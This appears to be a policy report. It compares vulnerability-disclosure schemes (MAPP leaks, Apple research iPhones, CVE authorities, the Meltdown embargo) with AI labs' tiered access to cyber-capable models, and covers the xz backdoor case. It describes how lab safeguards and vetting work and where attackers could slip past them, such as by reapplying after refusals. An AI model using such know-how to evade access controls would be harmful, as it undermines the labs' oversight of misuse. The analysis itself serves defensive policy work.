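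Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* recalls early speculation that the leak came from Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, or from the Zero Day Initiative, which had bought it from him. Both denied it. Microsoft then announced, in Wee's *MAPP update: taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*, that it had removed a member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, which had breached its non-disclosure agreement. Burt (2012), in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, dates the announcement to 3 May, seven weeks after the code appeared.

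Microsoft did not explain how it had traced the leak or what exactly DPTech had done. Accounts of the breach and the removal therefore rest on Microsoft's word, and they do not establish whether anyone at DPTech meant to help attackers. Removing DPTech could not undo the leak, because the code was already on a public forum.

The evidence for a second suspected leak, in 2025, is much weaker. The suspected leak involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. Microsoft told programme members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and said it first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information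 to build exploits. He based this on the timing and on attack traffic that came mostly from China.

The timing fits a leak, but the programme was not the only possible source. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, and attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied involvement. Satter reported on 20 August, in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, that Microsoft would not disclose the status of its investigation or identify the companies it had restricted.

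Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to several Chinese companies without announcing a culprit. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the limits took effect in July and covered members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Under the programme's current rules, those members get only general information, six hours ahead. Microsoft's partner list still includes Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese firms.

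The new limit depends on a company's legal position, so it applies to a Chinese antivirus maker however careful the company is. That is reasonable if the fear is that a government could compel disclosure, because a careful company would still have a legal duty to comply. But the company's customers also lose protection, without anyone having to show that the company did anything wrong.

### Apple's research iPhones

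Apple's programme is the closest of the four to model access because it lends researchers a tool, a research iPhone. An ordinary iPhone blocks its owner from inspecting much of its software, so researchers usually have to defeat those protections before they can study that software. According to AppleInsider's *Applications now open for Apple's 2026 Security Research Device Program*, the research phone gives users a command line and lets them run a modified kernel and choose which privileges a program has. SecurityWeek's *Apple Seeks Researchers for 2026 iPhone Security Program* dates the scheme to 2020.

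Applicants to Apple's Security Research Device Program need a record of finding security problems. According to Apple, they must also be adults in an eligible country and must not have worked for the company in the past 12 months. Apple originally required a record on its own platforms and membership of its developer programme, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020). It now also counts work on other modern systems, which helps skilled people who have never worked on iPhones, perhaps because they lacked one they could inspect.

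The student described earlier, who has won competitions but has no published findings, would still struggle to qualify alone but could get access through a teacher. Apple (2023) also offered phones to selected university teachers, who could ask to authorise several users in a class or laboratory. The teacher takes responsibility, and the students get experience without each needing a record.

Apple selects a limited number of people each year, so meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a phone. The phone has to stay on the researcher's premises, and nobody may use it as an everyday device. The loan lasts 12 months unless Apple renews it, and Apple can take a phone back without accusing anyone of misconduct.

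The most disputed condition has been secrecy. Under the launch terms, researchers could not discuss a flaw with others until a publication date set by Apple. Apple promised to work in good faith towards a fix as soon as practical, but did not commit to a deadline. Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, said the condition ruled the team out. Project Zero normally published after 90 days whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. Apple's rule kept unfixed flaws secret, but it also excluded some of the best iPhone researchers because they disagreed with Apple about deadlines.

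### The authorities that number flaws

CVE Numbering Authorities decide whether a report describes a real flaw, give the flaw an identifier and publish the record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists examples of these authorities, including software companies, open-source maintainers, researchers, national response teams and bug bounty firms. The programme doesn't require a particular certificate or a minimum number of discoveries.

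An applicant must define its scope, meaning the products or flaws it will cover. A software company might cover only its own products. A research group might cover flaws it discovers, unless another authority already covers the product. A supervising organisation, called a Root, approves the scope, and the programme's Secretariat gives final approval. The authority must also publish a contact address and a disclosure policy.

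In return it gets the first chance to assign identifiers within its scope. It does not regularly receive other organisations' secrets, which helps explain why admission can be so broad. AI labs that accept CVE status as evidence in an application should keep in mind that it shows an organisation handles flaws in a defined set of products, but is little evidence of how that organisation would behave with a powerful tool for attacking other people's software.

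Under the rules, an authority has 72 hours to respond to a request about a publicly known flaw. If it doesn't, a Root must step in and, if the flaw is real, direct another authority to assign the identifier. An authority also has 72 hours to publish a record after making one of its identifiers public. Someone who disagrees with an authority's judgement can use a formal dispute process, which matters because many authorities rule on flaws in their own products.

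An organisation that breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly faces a review, and the CVE Board may revoke its status. An organisation can also lose its status by failing to answer messages. In its standard letter for these cases, the CVE Program tells the organisation that it may reapply.

### Who was left out of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Many people left out of the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in computer processors, learned they had been excluded only when the flaws became public. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed, then discarding those that aren't. The flaws let a program use traces of the discarded work to read data in memory that should have been off limits, such as passwords or, on a shared server, another customer's data.

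Disclosure of the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws began in June 2017, when Google's Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Over those seven months, the group that knew grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, core Linux developers and the largest commercial Linux distributions. The group had no public admission criteria, and companies generally heard through existing business or technical contacts. The embargo ended six days early, on 3 January, after unusual public changes to Linux led outsiders to guess at a serious processor flaw and the press reported on it.

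FreeBSD's developers learned of the flaws only in late December. OpenBSD's developers and many smaller hosting companies found out when the public did. Intel later told the US Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the news broke.

Developers of the smaller systems had to redesign a sensitive part of the kernel after the attack was public. OpenBSD added its main protection against Meltdown in late February, about seven weeks after disclosure, and FreeBSD released patches for a supported version in mid-March. Late notice doesn't explain the whole delay, because DragonFly BSD, another small system, had a Meltdown fix within days. But developers who had known for months could do most of this work before attackers knew what to look for.

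Smaller hosting companies had to plan emergency restarts and answer worried customers with little information from the chipmakers. Several, including Scaleway and Packet, set up a shared chat group to pool what they knew. The total harm is hard to measure. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on the excluded systems during those weeks, so the strongest evidence of harm is the lost time and longer exposure.

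The companies running the embargo had reason to keep the group small, because processor fixes take months and one careless recipient could have exposed nearly every computer in use. That reason is weaker in the final days, when the fixes exist and the publication date is set. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Alexander later suggested telling the wider list about hardware flaws about a week before a fixed publication date. Ormandy had already given the list two days' notice of Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, in 2023. Notifying the list would still not reach everyone, because it now includes FreeBSD and NetBSD but not OpenBSD or most hosting companies.

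### The design choices compared

The Meltdown and Spectre embargo belongs in the comparison because its organisers made the same choices without publishing any rules.

| Choice | linux-distros | Microsoft | Apple | CVE authorities | Meltdown and Spectre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria or discretion | Nine criteria, public discussion | Public criteria, private decision | Public criteria, then selection by Apple | Public rules, approved scope | Private discretion |
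| Vouching | Required | Not required | Not required, though teachers can bring in students | Not required | Informal contacts |
| Duties in return | A share of the list's work | Protections and two reports per release | Secrecy until the publication date | Prompt answers and public records | Silence while preparing fixes |
| Size of group | 24 systems across both lists | Dozens of companies | A limited number each year | Open to many kinds of organisation | Mostly large companies |
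| Length of secrecy | Up to 14 days | Six hours to five days before the fix | Until a date Apple sets | Depends on each authority's policy | Seven months |
| Removal | By the moderator, including for inactivity | Suspension or expulsion | Loan expires | Revocation, with a right to reapply | No published procedure |

There is too little evidence to rank the schemes by their leaks. Microsoft has one confirmed breach by a member, but it had an unusually good chance of recognising its own material when the code appeared. A member who quietly passes a flaw to a government may never be caught. The schemes also differed in which secrets they shared and for how long.

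Openwall's ten-day test checks whether a distribution can release fixes quickly, which is what makes early notice useful, so it is a better basis for eligibility than the distribution's fame. Vouching draws on knowledge of applicants that a form can't capture, but it favours those who already know the right people. Openwall reduces that problem by also letting someone from its public mailing list vouch for an applicant, because newcomers can become known there without an invitation.

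Discretion allows a company to act on intelligence that it cannot publish. Microsoft may have had such intelligence in 2025, and a purely objective rule would have made it wait. But outsiders cannot tell a well-founded restriction from an unfair one. A scheme can limit the damage by giving the affected member its reasons in private, even when it cannot publish them.

### Where model access differs

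An embargoed flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the fix, but a model can go on to find other flaws, including in software that nobody had in mind when the lab approved the user. The risk of giving someone model access therefore lasts longer than the risk of telling them about a bug under a week's embargo, and it makes sense to review their access more often. Apple's yearly loan is a better precedent for this than a mailing-list subscription with no end date.

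The risk of adding members also differs between mailing lists and model access programmes. Everyone on a mailing list receives the same secret, so the first leak does most of the damage. Giving another person access to a model doesn't reveal what existing users have found, but each dishonest user can cause separate harm, so a second attacker may be as dangerous as the first. A lab therefore has to consider how much harm each additional user could do and how quickly it would notice, rather than adopt a list's ideal size of 20 or 30 members.

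Unlike Openwall and Microsoft, a lab that runs a model on its own computers can record requests, limit their number and close an account within minutes. In 2012, Microsoft took seven weeks to announce who had breached its agreement, and it couldn't take the code back. Logs could make a similar investigation faster, provided that users have not opted out of logging and that someone examines the logs.

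That control doesn't cover exploits and descriptions of unfixed flaws that a user has already copied. These can leak like any other secret, so a trusted-access programme that vets its users also needs rules for handling their findings. Those rules should include the protections that linux-distros has developed, such as a named group of recipients, a publication date and a duty to report leaks.

OpenBSD's developers could do nothing about Meltdown before it was disclosed because they did not know it existed, and their disadvantage began to shrink once the details were public. A maintainer without access to a restricted model, by contrast, knows the model exists and can use a weaker one, but their exclusion has no set end date. They remain at a disadvantage until the lab widens access or a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

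## What AI labs require at each level of access

A maintainer who works alone can apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI for reduced refusals, but only at the lowest access tier, because both companies reserve the higher tiers for organisations. They publish their requirements on help pages, which they revise often. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is dated 6 October 2026, but Anthropic must have edited it since, because it lists Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November. OpenAI revised its main Daybreak page on 30 November.

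### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's higher access tiers permit work that more closely resembles a real attack. Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers investigating break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, and triaging and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, as well as building attack tools and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference at every tier.

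Anyone on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and must describe their security work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Once approved, it can add users with no default limit, while an individual's approval covers only that person. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

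News coverage of the launch described a stricter rule. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Help Net Security both reported that individual researchers need a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's help page doesn't list such a record among the things to prepare for Defense Access, though a reviewer may still look for one in the description of the applicant's work. A skilled student who has never published a finding therefore can't tell from these accounts whether applying is worthwhile.

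Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and requires an Enterprise plan or an API plan, which lets a customer's own programs send requests to the model. A testing firm can qualify with one public proof of its standing, such as an industry accreditation, but a company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, the team itself and the permission for each test. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed its decisions.

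Specialized Access allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time for the review. It tells operators of critical infrastructure that most of them don't need this tier.

Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, use devices and accounts that the organisation controls, and restrict outgoing network connections. They also need a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or hardware key, which a fake website can't capture. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on, which puts all staff logins under one central system, and malware protection on every device.

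Defense Access has lighter rules, which will tighten on 15 December 2026. Until then, any form of multi-factor login is enough, and users must replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request, so anyone who copies it can use the account until it expires. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted service and receives a short-lived credential. A volunteer who uses Claude only through a subscription may never need an API key, but a project that wants to scan each new release automatically will probably need someone to set up a replacement for the key.

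The page gives conflicting instructions on API keys for the higher tiers, Red Team and Specialized. According to one passage, applicants should replace their keys every seven days, but according to the setup instructions, they should turn them off. An organisation that plans to automate its work should ask which applies before building anything.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gave reasons why an organisation might not get access. Anthropic considers whether the organisation mainly does defensive work and whether a government could compel it to hand over its access. Microsoft had the same concern about government compulsion with some Chinese members of its early-warning scheme, but it applies a fixed rule, while Anthropic weighs the risk alongside other factors. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military,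 intelligence or police customers, which could exclude a firm that sells exploits to governments even if its staff have excellent credentials.

Participants in the programme usually have to let Anthropic keep their prompts and responses so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default retention period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations with an existing exemption can keep it. This condition was one of the two that discouraged the engineer in the November case.

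### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue covers vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, which a slightly older OpenAI page describes as penetration testing, red teaming (simulating a real attacker's campaign) and developing or validating exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red as an exception.

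Before starting the identity check, an individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region and have an eligible paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's strictest login setting, and register a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or computer instead, because nobody can copy the login secret off a physical key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

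The key makes an approved account much harder to steal, which matters because a thief would also get the reduced refusals. But it gives OpenAI no evidence that the owner can find or fix flaws. Advanced Account Security also turns off passwords and ordinary email recovery, so an owner who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. The setting isn't available on employer-managed accounts, so a maintainer with a company account may need a separate personal one.

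OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. They fill in a form, and a company called Persona checks that the business is what it claims to be. OpenAI also reviews eligibility and suitability before deciding whether to grant Blue, Red or both. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest specialised model, needs a further approval and by default accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed.

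OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't specify which certificates, memberships or test reports would satisfy it. Reviewers can therefore accept a good applicant with an unusual history, but an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will qualify.

The terms in OpenAI's application form for organisations add a financial risk. If someone uses a customer's credentials in a way that breaks the programme's terms, and a third party brings a claim over it, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this are exempt. One employee's mistake could put a three-person testing firm out of business, while a large bank could probably absorb the cost.

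Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry still have to apply to Anthropic for the programme, and customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

The table compares the tiers as they stood at the end of November, with Anthropic's December change included.

| | Anthropic Defense | Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic Specialized | OpenAI Blue | OpenAI Red |
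|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, validating flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | High-risk tests of critical systems | Triage, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
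| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 | No published number | No published number |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of work | Proof of testing work, by type of applicant | Authority to test such systems, review with the US government | Identity check, or business check and suitability review | Business check, suitability review and separate approval |
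| Main security controls | Multi-factor login; from 15 December phishing-resistant login and no static API keys | Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, background checks | Red Team controls, single sign-on, malware protection | Physical key for individuals | Single sign-on |
| Models with reduced refusals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The same models, with fewer blocks | The same models, with the fewest blocks | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | General models including GPT-6.2, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber by separate approval |

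### What the lowest tier is worth

Anthropic gives every tier the same models but varies how much the safeguards block, and it has promised each tier its future models too. A lone maintainer can therefore use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model for security work. Anthropic says this is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general sale with stricter safeguards. Access was much narrower in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen.

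OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards by access level. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5. They can also use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but with the same safeguards as any other customer. Only Red access loosens the safeguards on those newer models, and individuals can't get it.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra fall between these two groups. They normally keep standard safeguards under Blue, but a Blue user whose employer has Red approval can receive reduced refusals on them. Two equally skilled Blue users can therefore get different answers to the same request, depending on where they work. OpenAI promises on its troubleshooting page to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users generally, but gives no date.

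In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle behind the company's tiers, that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Keeping the newest models out of Blue is consistent with that principle, because a more capable model does more harm in the wrong hands. But Blue becomes less useful with each release unless OpenAI adds the new model. An individual approved for Blue in December 2026 has to choose between OpenAI's best general model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses fewer requests.

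Defense users can access Mythos but can't use all of its capabilities. The safeguards at this tier stopped most of the attack exercises in Anthropic's October test. In OpenAI's August test, removing the filters also barely helped approved defenders with advanced requests. Neither test shows how often the lowest tiers help a maintainer confirm a reported flaw and check the repair. Judging only by the published rules, Anthropic offers individuals more.

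### How Glasswing partners were chosen, and where they went

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it did not ask partners for most of the evidence it now asks of testing firms. It selected the partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their software would do. In April it let participating organisations beyond the launch partners scan open-source code as well as their own. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the project. Maintainers who wanted access had to apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, about which Anthropic gave no details in its announcement.

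For the June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Many were vendors whose software other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic had worked with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government for several weeks beforehand. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic didn't publish a threshold that organisations could use to judge whether they qualified.

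By August the US government had a larger role in the expansion. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described work with the government to extend Glasswing to defenders of critical infrastructure with strict security controls.

Choosing organisations by how much damage a flaw in their systems could cause makes sense when only a few dozen can have a model. A flaw in a widely used browser or operating system threatens far more people than one in a regional company's website, and the software's makers can fix it themselves. But a company with many users won't necessarily use the model well. This approach also favours organisations that a lab already knows. OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined its own programme by mid-April. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five had also been Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike,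 JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access. They can keep using their current models on their existing terms without new approval. The new programme's rules apply to their use of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

The transfer doesn't fit the new tier's purpose very well. Anthropic chose many members because they write important software, while a new applicant for Specialized Access has to show that it tests systems like power grids and that Red Team Access isn't enough. A browser maker might not qualify today, because its developers could do much of their defensive work with Defense Access and write exploits for their own product with Red Team Access. Anthropic had practical reasons not to review these members again, since they had spent months working through large numbers of flaws and a gap in access would have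 interrupted that work. Still, these members now have the fewest blocks partly because they joined early.

### A maintainer confirming a flaw

A hypothetical maintainer looks after an image-reading library alone and without pay. Someone reports that a damaged image can make the library write outside its allotted memory. She wants to know whether the report is correct before she spends a weekend on it.

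Anthropic would let the library's maintainer apply for Defense Access as an individual. She would need her ID, a paid plan and a secure login. On the Pro plan, Mythos models also cost extra usage credits, unless she has help from a scheme for open-source maintainers. Anthropic's list of things to prepare doesn't include proof that she maintains the library, so her responsibility for the code formally counts for little.

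Once approved, she can ask the model to validate the flaw, for instance by making an image that crashes the library. She can't ask for a complete exploit to find out whether an attacker could take over a computer, because Anthropic puts exploit development in Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The boundary between validation and exploit development is hard to place, because a file that triggers a flaw is also the first part of an exploit. Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into blocks on permitted work.

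At OpenAI, she would also need a physical security key, and she might not get as far in investigating the report. Blue covers triage and checking that her patch works, but OpenAI lists proof-of-concept exploits under Red. She could use GPT-6 Sol to trace the damaged image through her code and judge whether the report is plausible, but the model might refuse to produce a working demonstration.

A maintainer who runs an exploit on her own laptop harms nobody, but the same file could work against every program that includes her library, and she might leak it or have it stolen. That is a good reason to restrict exploits, but it applies equally to a company employee who writes one for the same library. The employee can qualify for a higher tier because the lab has a contract with the employer and can more easily check who is responsible, so the rule depends more on ease of checking than on the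 risk of this particular task.

A maintainer might get access if a software foundation hosts her project and applies for her. The foundation would have to attest to background checks and control of her device, which is normal for staff but awkward for volunteers. A project that isn't a legal entity has no registration number to put on the application.

### A bounty hunter with no company

A bug bounty hunter with six CVE credits and no company would also get Defense Access. Anthropic counts independent bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use, so the hunter doesn't need the separate approval for client work. But if a bounty programme pays only for a proven exploit, the hunter would need Red Team Access to write one, and can't apply for it.

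A testing firm with a recent CVE credit in its name needs no other proof of its work for Anthropic, but an individual with six credits can still be ineligible. The difference can't be based on skill, because a credit is equally good evidence of skill whether it names a person or a company.

In principle, the hunter could register a company and get a new finding credited to it. The rule for firms with a CVE credit sets no minimum company age, so the company wouldn't have to wait a year. It would need an Enterprise or API plan, accounts on its own domain and the other security controls, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets its criteria. These conditions would improve the hunter's account security and give Anthropic a business to contract with, but they wouldn't change the hunter's ability or intentions.

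OpenAI also limits the hunter to Blue access. A bounty programme can supply the permission OpenAI requires for testing someone else's system, but that permission doesn't give the hunter Red access. The hunter's credits may help in the review, though OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives them.

### A testing firm in its eighth month

Two experienced testers left a large consultancy eight months ago and registered their own firm. Both have recognised certificates, and their clients are satisfied. They need Red Team Access because clients pay them to attack systems.

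A testing firm can qualify with Anthropic in two ways. The first is to present one of four proofs in its own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation from a scheme such as CREST. A firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. The new firm meets all the requirements of this second route except that its registration is less than a year old.

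The firm therefore has to wait four months or obtain one of the other proofs. In the meantime, Anthropic would give it Defense Access if it qualifies, but that tier doesn't cover penetration testing. Whichever tier it had, the firm would also need a second approval before using the programme for clients.

A registration date is easy to check and hard to backdate, and it stops someone from creating a company and applying as a testing firm the next day. It is a poor measure of skill here, since the testers brought years of experience with them. The CVE route is also more lenient. Another firm, only two months old, could qualify with one recent credit for a minor flaw, because the one-year rule applies only to firms without any of the four proofs.

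OpenAI publishes no minimum age, so the eight months might not matter. More importantly, the firm may not be able to use Daybreak for its business at all. OpenAI allows penetration testing under Red and lets users test other people's systems with explicit permission. But it restricts ordinary Daybreak access to internal work, excluding security services that a company offers to others, and sends customers with external services to a separate partner programme. The firm should settle whether its work is allowed before it signs the indemnity.

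### A hospital's own red team

Nex Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, gives regional hospitals as an example of who can have Defense Access. If a large hospital employs people to attack its systems and report weaknesses, it should apply for Red Team Access for those testers. That level also covers ordinary computer systems in critical sectors.

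To prove that it has a security programme, the hospital can submit an outside audit certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or evidence of a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. As an operator of critical infrastructure, it can instead cite a legal security obligation for its sector. Anthropic also wants the hospital's listing in a sector registry, the team's name, lead and rough size, and confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance. To show the team's competence, the hospital can submit certificates, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test.

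This suits testers who never publish, because one good internal report can replace CVE credits. It works less well for a small hospital that has no team of its own and hires outsiders once a year. Anthropic expects the outside firm to apply, so the hospital can get such testing only if its supplier qualifies. If the supplier is the eight-month-old firm, the hospital has to wait until that firm qualifies.

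Of the four applicants, the hospital has the easiest case for Red at OpenAI, because its team tests its own systems and keeps the access internal. It would still have to pass the suitability review without knowing what evidence is enough.

With Anthropic's approval, the team could attack the hospital's email, patient records and staff accounts, but it would probably be blocked if it moved on to life-support equipment. Help Net Security reported that Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm and on tests of high-risk safety systems. The hospital could apply for Specialized Access, but running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and it would have to show which authorised tests the lower tier prevents. Here the rule does reflect the risk, because a mistaken command to a ventilator could injure someone even when the tester has permission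 and knows the equipment.

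## Checking identity, competence and intent

When a lab calls a user "verified", it may have checked up to three things: whether the applicant is the person or organisation they claim to be, whether they can do the work, and whether they will use the model well. A passport helps establish identity but is almost no evidence of competence or intent. A maintainer who wants to confirm a crash in her own library may not need to prove much skill. A firm paid to test a bank's systems by attacking them should offer some evidence of all three.

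Intent is the hardest to check because a lab can only infer it from past behaviour, what others say about the applicant and what the applicant would lose if caught.

### What each check can establish

| Check | Main question it answers | Cost to an honest applicant | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Is this the named person? | Giving up anonymity and handing over personal data | Forged or borrowed papers, or genuine papers from a hostile government |
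| Business registration | Does the organisation exist? | Fees, paperwork and sometimes a wait | Almost anyone can register a company, and the record says little about its staff |
| Certification | Can they do the work? | Exam fees and study time | A skilled criminal can pass, and a skilled volunteer may never have sat the exam |
| CVE credit | Can they do the work, and have they reported flaws properly before? | Months of work, often unpaid | Minor flaws count as much as serious ones, and people who write fixes get few credits |
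| Reference | Can they do the work, and do colleagues trust them? | Knowing someone whose word the lab accepts | Referees may be friends or inventions, or may know only the person's work |
| Background check | Has anyone caught them doing harm before? | Loss of privacy, delay, and old offences counting against them | It misses anyone who has not been caught |

Identity checks are cheap for the lab. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which argues for restricting dual-use requests to vetted users, cites a commercial service that charges from $2 per check. The checks also indirectly discourage some misuse, because a banned user can't easily return under another name and the police know whom to look for.

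A lab can at least check that the other evidence is genuine. Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This catches forged certificates, but not dishonest people who hold real ones. The reliability of a background check depends on the employer that attests to it.

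A lab can also ask applicants about their intent directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use for review, much as many universities require for dual-use experiments. Dishonest applicants can write a convincing statement too, but the lab can compare it with their later requests. For example, if a user said they would triage reports for an image library and then starts asking about hospital networks, the lab can ask them to explain the change.

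### What a check costs in honest applicants

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them are malicious. The lab's check rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones. It admits 10 malicious people and 8,955 honest ones. It rejects 40 malicious people and 995 honest ones, so 96% of the people it rejects are honest.

That percentage looks bad mostly because few of the applicants were malicious. The check's value depends on how much harm one attacker can do compared with the good an honest user does. If an average honest user's defensive work counts as one unit, the check loses 995 units and prevents the harm that 40 attackers would have done. It therefore breaks even if each attacker would have done about 25 units of harm (995 ÷ 40).

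If the model is only slightly better than one that anybody can download, access might let an attacker do five extra units of harm. The check would then prevent 200 units of harm but cause 995. If the model can write complete exploits for software that millions of people use, and nothing similar is available elsewhere, access might let an attacker do 1,000 extra units of harm, and the same check would prevent 40,000.

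If there were five malicious applicants instead of 50 and nothing else changed, the check would stop four of them and still reject about 1,000 honest people. To break even, each attacker it stopped would have to have been capable of about 250 units of harm, ten times as much as before. A lab therefore needs to estimate how many attackers apply before it can decide how strict to be, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules give an estimate.

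A second check helps less. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would stop eight of the 10 remaining attackers and reject another 896 honest people, which puts the break-even point at about 112 units. It would do worse if it tested the same thing as the first, because someone who can get past a passport check can probably register a company too. A check of something different, such as whether the applicant maintains the project they name, is likely to catch more of the people the first missed.

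Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which also changes the result. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and all 50 attackers tried up to three times, about 24 would get in instead of 10. Most of the honest applicants would get in too. Real attempts aren't independent, since reviewers can look at the earlier application and someone without a passport will fail every time. But a persistent attacker can learn from each refusal, while an honest volunteer may give up.

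The calculation also treats all honest applicants as equally useful. The sole maintainer of a library that runs on every phone is far more useful to defence than the average applicant, and volunteers like that are among the people most likely to lack a company affiliation or a certificate. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and the effect on defence depends on who those applicants are as well as how many are declined.

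### A maintainer with an excellent record

Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in xz, would have passed most tests of competence. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution under that name to October 2021. Jia Tan went on to contribute useful improvements. During 2022, several other accounts, probably fake, urged the project's unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over more control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first official release. The backdoor appeared in February 2024 and would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in.

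Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it within weeks because the login service on his machine was using more processing power than usual. He published a warning on 29 March.

Almost everything Jia Tan had done until then was real work. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counted only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code) among much ordinary activity. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), most of the apparently legitimate contributions are still in the source code. A lab that reviewed Jia Tan in mid-2023 would have found a maintainer with more than a year of good contributions and the founder's trust. Admission checks can't find evidence of an attack that the applicant hasn't made yet.

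Having to build a long record makes an attack more expensive. Cox estimates in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that two years of a competent engineer's time probably costs less than a million dollars, and that the finished backdoor might have been worth billions. Someone who wants quick money from a stolen database is unlikely to wait two years, but an intelligence agency could easily afford two years of an engineer's work.

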